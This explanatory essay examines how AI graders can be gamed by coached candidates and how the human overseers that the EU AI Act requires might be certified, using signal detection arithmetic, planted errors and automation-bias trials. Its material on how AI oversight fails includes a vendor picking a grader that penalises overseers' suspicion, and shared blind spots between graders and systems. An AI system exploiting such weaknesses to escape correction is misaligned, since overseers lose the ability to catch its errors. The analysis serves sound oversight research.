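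Older scorers have the same weakness. *AI-assisted Writing* (Jiangang Hao, 2026) describes a study in which e-rater gave AI-generated GRE essays higher marks than human raters did. ETS had trained e-rater on essays written by people, in which clean grammar and clear organisation usually go with sound reasoning. AI-generated essays have both even when the reasoning is poor. Supervision can stop candidates from using AI during an exam, but not from writing in a style they have already learned from it.

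### How people behave when an AI will judge them

Testing a grader with altered answers shows how it responds to tricks, but candidates also change what they write once they know a machine will mark it. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, point out that users of AI judges usually stop validating them once the scores match some reference. Following Messick, they argue that a valid evaluation must also consider the consequences of using the scores, and a change in how people answer is one such consequence.

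*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a person. Most seemed to believe that an AI values analysis over feeling.

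In another of the studies, some people described themselves without expecting to be assessed. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. With a selection threshold of 6, 27 percent of participants would have been selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of that 27 percent is probably due to ordinary inconsistency, since few people fill in a questionnaire identically twice.

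An exploratory result from the same study, more important for ethics tests, was that people who expected an AI assessor also played down ethical and social considerations in how they approach tasks. If that carries over to written dilemmas, a thoughtful candidate might leave out a frightened family or an embarrassed colleague because she thinks an AI gives credit only for logic. Acuity's features reward considering several people's perspectives, so she would lose marks she deserved. Messick called this kind of problem construct-irrelevant difficulty.

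Changing what people believed about AI assessors changed how they presented themselves. In a study by Goergen and colleagues, people asked to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human assessor. Telling people that an AI would screen them first and a person would make the final decision reduced but did not remove their tendency to appear more analytical to an AI. An exam board could tell candidates that the grader credits concern for others, which would help honest candidates show what they can do but would also tell the others which phrases to learn.

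Those studies measured how people described themselves, not how well they performed a task. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30 percent. They told about half that ChatGPT would rank the captions and the rest that a graduate student would.

| | ChatGPT as judge | Human judge |
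|---|---|---|
| Average caption length (characters) | 251 | 229 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average mark from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average mark from three graduate students (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote more in less time than people who expected a human judge, and pasted text about twice as often, which suggests more help from outside tools. ChatGPT gave them lower marks, so if they were trying to suit it, they failed. Graduate student graders gave them slightly higher marks, mainly because pasted captions scored well. Among captions of the same length, those written for a human judge scored 0.12 to 0.21 SD higher with both ChatGPT and the graduate students. That comparison is debatable because the choice of judge also changed how much people wrote.

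Human graders in this experiment rewarded length more than the AI did. An extra 100 characters added about one point to a caption's score from the graduate students and half a point to its score from ChatGPT. Longer captions often contained more detail, so some of this reward was fair. But replacing an AI grader with people does not remove the incentive to write more.

### Practising against a similar model

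Nobody in these experiments could practise against the judge before the work counted, but candidates for a real AI-graded exam could come close. The Acuity grader uses GPT-5 models, which anyone can pay to use. A candidate could write an answer to a dilemma, ask a similar model to mark it against the skills the test is said to measure, change a sentence and ask again, repeating this fifty times in an evening.

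A human coach can only guess what examiners like from a few past results, whereas a practice model can score a candidate's answers as many times as she wants before the exam, without the examiner seeing the scores.

The practice model doesn't have to be an exact copy of the real grader. Suppose a candidate tries out twenty stock sentences that add nothing to an answer. Their effects on a mark average zero with an SD of 0.2 points, and their effects on the practice model correlate at 0.5 with their effects on the real grader. On average, the sentence that does best in practice will raise the practice mark by about 0.37 points and the real mark by about 0.19. That is slightly more than Walsh and Ivan's polite sentence achieved, and the candidate can find it without knowing the real grader's features or weights. Żatuchin's finding of a shared taste among models makes some correlation plausible,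 but Żatuchin did not measure it for sentences in answers to dilemmas.

Practice of this kind could also improve judgment. If feedback from the model shows that an answer ignored the night-shift nurse who must carry out the decision, the candidate may remember to think of such people next time.

The closest evidence on raising AI scores without better answers comes from the counseling trial by Louie and colleagues, which could not distinguish better counseling from better imitation of what the expert annotators liked. The trials of AI tutoring for ordinary exams used questions with fixed answers, so wording could not earn marks.

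The usual defences are weaker against this kind of coaching. ETS checks essays for repetition and memorised text before scoring them, and Jiangang Hao reports that software can now identify AI-generated essays with high accuracy. But a candidate who has practised with an AI model writes the exam answer in her own words, on the set topic. Examiners can look for similar answers from customers who bought the same template, but an AI coach can help each customer develop a different answer.

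## Certifying the people who oversee AI systems

Anyone sitting an exam for overseers could use an AI coach too. No such exam has high stakes yet, but European law will soon require many organisations to appoint overseers for their AI systems, and employers will want a simple way, such as a certificate, to show that they chose competent people. Some research examines how well people oversee automated systems, but on several points the only guide is experience with other exams.

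### What the law requires

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control medical devices. Article 14 covers human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges the company that provides a high-risk system to supply it in a way that enables overseers to do five things:

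- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

A provider meets this design duty by making the five things possible, and nobody has to show that a particular overseer can do them. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has the duty concerning people. Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not define competence or specify how to prove it.

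These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments also softened a general duty to train staff. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, organisations previously had to ensure AI literacy among their staff and must now support its development.

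### The certificates on offer

There appears to be no official certificate for overseers. Article 26 does not mention one, and the Commission does not require one even as proof of AI literacy. Internal training records are enough, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) points out that the duty to train overseers is separate and still applies. Many organisations have made little progress on it. Teams asked to document who oversees a system tend to point to an organizational chart, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*.

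Technical standards may eventually fill some of the gap. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, with clauses on testing for automation bias and on training material for overseers. Its only clause headed "competency requirements" concerns people who review remote biometric identifications, such as face matches. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. iTeh Standards' *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) lists a European committee's draft requirements for AI ethicists, but advising on a system as an ethicist is a different job from overseeing it.

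Private companies have moved faster. Tonex sells a two-day course that ends with an exam and the title Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional. The exam has multiple-choice, matching and scenario questions on topics such as governance, risk and auditing. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists the course in its training catalogue as *Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional (CHAIOP)*, but this does not make the certificate official. Two better-known credentials, the AI Governance Professional from the privacy association IAPP and the Advanced in AI Audit from the auditors' association ISACA, also use multiple-choice exams, which cover laws, risk frameworks and audit methods.

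Someone who passes these exams probably knows what oversight should involve. But none of them puts a working system in front of the candidate and records whether she notices its mistakes.

### Checklists, empirical tests and an objection to both

An inspector could check a deployer's oversight with a checklist or by watching the overseers work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare the two approaches. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap and resemble existing audits, but oversight could fail even when every answer is yes. The list could also grow indefinitely, because the overseer's skills, the length of her shifts and many other things might belong on it.

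In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they spot bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it costs far more. It requires researchers trained in psychology or in how people use computers, and reliable conclusions often take several studies. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody knows how often to repeat a test after the system or the staff change.

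Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. That seems the wrong trigger, because an overseer with complete training records and a working stop button gets a clear result on the checklist even if she never notices a problem. A certificate from a written exam would have the same weakness, since an inspector would treat it as one more item on the checklist.

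Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies assign to them. Worse, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a person is supposedly watching. Green would require government agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit it for public review, before adopting an algorithm.

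If Green is right, certification could do harm by making ineffective oversight look professional. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger, the illusion of control that arises when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to prevent it. The disagreement is about whether some people, in some jobs, can oversee a system reliably. An empirical test with a fixed standard can answer that, because it allows for the possibility that nobody passes. An exam with a pass mark set to certify a steady share of candidates cannot, because some would pass even if none could oversee the system reliably.

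### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

An overseer can make a mistake by letting a wrong output through or by flagging a right one. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, using a theory psychologists developed to study people looking for faint signals, such as blips on a radar screen.

In this theory, each output gives the overseer a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but there is overlap, because some errors look plausible and some correct answers look odd. The overseer flags every output whose impression exceeds her personal threshold. Her sensitivity, called d-prime, is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and right outputs, counted in SDs:

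d-prime = z(share of wrong outputs flagged) − z(share of right outputs flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Suppose an overseer catches 80 percent of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of right ones. Her d-prime is 0.84 − (−1.64), or 2.49 using unrounded values. A coach then tells her to flag anything that looks even slightly doubtful. She now catches 90 percent of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 15 percent of right ones, which lowers her d-prime to 2.32.

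The table assumes an exam with 100 wrong and 100 right outputs, followed by live work with 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Before coaching | After coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Exam: wrong outputs caught | 80 | 90 |
| Exam: right outputs wrongly flagged | 5 | 15 |
| Exam: judgments correct | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| d-prime | 2.49 | 2.32 |
| Live work: wrong outputs caught | 80 | 90 |
| Live work: right outputs wrongly flagged | 495 | 1,485 |
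| Live work: share of flags that are real errors | 14% | 6% |

On a test that counts only the errors caught, the overseer scores ten points higher after coaching, although she has become slightly worse at telling errors from correct work. If her d-prime had stayed at 2.49, she could have caught 90 percent of the errors while wrongly flagging only 11 percent of the correct work. A candidate who flagged everything would get full marks on this test.

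An exam with 100 wrong and 100 right outputs could not reliably detect the small fall in one person's d-prime, because the fall is 0.17 and the standard error of her d-prime is about 0.25. An exam of this size can show that her extra catches came with extra false alarms, but it cannot rank two overseers of similar skill.

Flagging more can still be the right policy. In the live work above, coaching produces 99 additional false alarms for each additional error caught. If the system proposes insulin doses and a doctor needs two minutes to check each flag, catching ten more wrong doses means spending 33 hours on 990 false alarms, which most hospitals would consider worthwhile. If the system sorts routine correspondence, the extra checking is probably a waste of time. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the employer can set it in an afternoon. A certificate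 should therefore report d-prime and the threshold separately, since only d-prime measures how well the holder can tell good outputs from bad.

Overseers must act on errors as well as notice them. Gaube and colleagues list several things an overseer needs to intervene, including authority, relevant skills, a correct understanding of the situation and willingness to act. They also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. An overseer may see that an output is wrong and let it through because many more are waiting. A test should record what candidates do as well as what they notice, but an exam without a queue or an impatient manager will leave out much of what makes acting hard.

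### Exams contain many errors and live work contains few

An exam needs many wrong AI outputs to measure how well candidates catch them, but the frequency of errors affects how well people spot them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

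Experts behave similarly at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal workload. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12 percent. An exam built like that session would have shown radiologists catching 88 percent of cancers, compared with 70 percent in daily practice.

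Rare errors seem mainly to raise people's threshold for reporting one. If the overseer in the example responded to rare errors by wrongly flagging only 0.5 percent of correct outputs, then with her d-prime of 2.49 she would catch just 46 percent of the wrong ones. Her exam result of 80 percent, though accurate for the exam, would be a badly misleading guide to her performance on the job.

The volunteers and the radiologists searched images themselves rather than checking an AI system's judgments, so their results apply to AI overseers only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because both tasks involve a long stream of mostly normal items. Overseers may even do worse, since the system has already presented each output as correct. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight often means long periods of passive monitoring, which people do poorly.

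An exam with a realistic error rate would be impractically long. If one output in a hundred contained an error, an exam with 100 errors would need 10,000 outputs, and a candidate who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 80 hours.

### Whether training improves oversight

The most relevant trial is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). It involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

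Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 21. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by roughly 28 points. Doctors in the second group were free to ignore the recommendations and had ample opportunity to become suspicious, since half the recommendations they saw were wrong.

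Because all the doctors had taken the training, the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it. But the result is discouraging for a law under which overseers should "remain aware" of automation bias, because the errors misled these doctors even though they had recently studied how to question AI output.

In an earlier review of automation research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey similarly concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Practice with actual failures seems to help more than warnings. In a small experiment, *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people learned to run a simulated process control system with help from an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked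 its advice more thoroughly than the others, though they were still somewhat complacent.

The most encouraging evidence comes from airport baggage screening. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007), in *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of x-ray screeners*, gave screeners computer training in recognising prohibited items. The screeners then got better at detecting threat images that software had inserted into their live work, including items that had not appeared in the training. The coaching experiments in earlier sections rarely found such transfer. The result needs some caution because Schwaninger's group had itself developed training software of this kind, and because screeners judge X-ray images without an AI system's verdict that could sway them. Better recognition would help overseers who cannot tell a wrong output from a right one, but it would help less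 with those who can and have stopped looking.

### Planting errors in live work

Airports in the United States and Europe routinely use the kind of planted images that measured the screeners' improvement. The software, known as threat image projection, adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener does not know in advance which bags it will alter, and she learns that the threat was artificial after she responds. The airport gets a continuous record of how many of these threats each screener detects, and the screener gets regular practice and feedback. Planting also makes threats less rare, which should keep her threshold for reporting them from rising.

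Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a similar feature for high-risk AI systems in a non-binding guide to Article 14. In "forced error" mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer analyses how people respond. For example, an insulin system might suggest an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor should reject it and enter the right one. A welfare system might propose a payment out of line with a family's income.

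AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause real errors. But overseers in a test environment know or soon guess that they are being tested, so their results are likely to resemble those from the radiologists' exam session more than those from the radiologists' daily work. Airports can run such tests during live work because an artificial gun cannot harm anyone. An AI system would need a reliable way to withhold a planted output from patients or applicants even if the overseer approved it. That should be feasible where outputs wait for approval, as in AESIA's two examples, and much harder where the system acts at once.

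Testing one person fairly with planted errors also takes time. Suppose a board plants 20 errors and requires the overseer to catch 14. Someone who catches 60 percent of errors in the long run would pass a quarter of the time, and someone who catches 80 percent would fail 9 percent of the time. Planting 100 errors would narrow the margin of error to about 8 points either way for someone who catches 80 percent. But an overseer who handles 100 outputs a day, one of them with a planted error, would need about five months to see that many. Planted errors therefore suit renewing a certificate better than granting one to a newcomer.

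### What coaching can do to each kind of test

A written dilemma exam, a simulation and a record of planted errors are open to coaching in different ways.

| Test | What coaching could raise without better oversight | Basis for this judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma exam | Marks for naming risks, promising to escalate and using approved phrases | Analogy with other judgment tests |
| Simulation with deliberate errors | Errors caught, by flagging more; recognition of the examiner's usual errors | Signal detection arithmetic, and analogy with exams that reuse questions; trials with doctors and system operators show that the format can reveal automation bias |
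| Planted errors in live work | Errors caught, by flagging more; recognition of planted items that recur | Signal detection arithmetic, and analogy with baggage screening |

The written exam is the most exposed to coaching. A candidate can learn to write that she would pause the system, tell her supervisor, document her concerns and consider who might be affected. A stock phrase earned extra marks from Acuity's AI grader, and in the pass-mark example, score gains that were purely test-specific let weak candidates pass. Nobody has measured either effect in an exam for overseers, but there is little reason to expect them to be smaller there, because candidates can easily memorise good advice on stopping a system and never have to stop one during the exam.

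In a simulation, the easiest coaching is to teach candidates to lower their threshold for flagging errors, and an examiner can cancel most of that gain by scoring d-prime. A coach can also collect descriptions of past exams and teach candidates the errors the examiner uses most often. This is gaming if the examiner invented the errors, but if the system really produces them, candidates are learning what the job requires. The Canadian licensing results, in which questions about harmful mistakes best predicted complaints, also favour drawing exam errors from the record of real failures.

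Live planting is hardest to coach for, since overseers don't know when an error is coming and have to perform well for months. But they may learn to recognise planted items by small oddities, or from colleagues who have seen them, so new items are constantly needed. Employers may also be tempted to coach. A deployer that wants to keep its certified staff could tell them to flag more during the months when they are assessed.

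A written exam is still useful where people disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, and that overseers in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning. An examiner can plant a wrong insulin dose, because doctors agree that it is wrong, or two identical job applications with different names and different rankings. It is harder to plant a shortlist that is unfair by one reasonable definition and fair by another. In that case the examiner needs to hear the overseer's reasons, and a conversation about a case the overseer has just handled would be harder to rehearse for than an essay.

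### An AI grader for AI overseers

The argument for AI grading is strongest where empirical tests are most expensive. Langer and colleagues worry about the cost of repeating tests after every update or change of staff. An AI system could generate fresh cases each time, run the simulation, score the written explanations and apply the same criteria to candidates in different countries. Fresh cases would also make leaked questions less useful. Human examiners who understand both the system and the field where it is used are scarce, and a board that relied on them alone would probably fall back on multiple-choice questions.

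An AI grader may miss the same errors as the system it helps to oversee. Suppose an exam contains 100 wrong outputs, and a grader with no answer key accepts 30 of them as correct because it is built on a model similar to the one that produced them. Overseer A catches 80 errors, spread evenly, so 24 of them are among those 30. The grader gives her credit for 56 and treats the other 24 as false alarms. Overseer B catches only the 70 errors that the grader recognizes. She gets 70 points and no penalty, although she is the worse overseer. She is also less useful, because a second AI system could have found the same 70 errors.

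The size of the overlap in this example is an assumption, and no published study seems to have measured it for overseers' exams. The evidence that models share a preference for model-written text makes some overlap plausible. An answer key removes the problem for planted errors, because a computer can check whether the overseer flagged the right outputs without a language model judging anything. Written explanations do need a judge, so shared blind spots and memorised phrases can still affect their scores.

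Certificates.dev, which certifies software developers, uses graders from several model families. *What does "AI-examined, human-certified" mean?* explains that three AI examiners read every answer, a board of developers signs the certificates and a human expert reviews every fail. Using different model families should help if their mistakes differ. Reviewing every fail protects candidates from unfair rejection, but coaching produces false passes, which are the dangerous mistakes when certifying overseers. A board with limited time for human review should spend much of it on candidates who passed narrowly.

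There is also a conflict of interest if a company that sells an AI system supplies the grader that certifies the system's overseers, because the company benefits when overseers rarely interfere. It could, without cheating, choose a grader that marks down excessive suspicion and defend the choice as a way to avoid false alarms. Training companies that also run the exams have a similar interest in high pass rates.

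The new international standard for bodies that certify people, ISO/IEC 17024, addresses some of this by requiring them to validate AI-generated results, maintain human oversight and be competent with the tools (ISO, 2026). According to *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026), the standard covers automatic scoring and requires bodies to assess the risks of each AI tool, tell candidates about it and make no certification decision by AI alone. The rules on impartiality allow the same body to train and examine candidates if it can show that it controls the risks. However, bodies accredited by ANAB, a large American accreditor, have until 31 March 2029 to comply, according to *ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (Melconian, 2026).

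Melconian adds that the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to some uses of AI in assessment from December 2027. A European exam board that used AI to grade overseers might then have to appoint someone to oversee the AI grader. That person would look for the few wrong scores among mostly correct ones, and would face the difficulties the exam is meant to test for. The board could apply the same remedy to its own staff by adding deliberately mis-scored answers to the examiners' queue and counting how many they correct.
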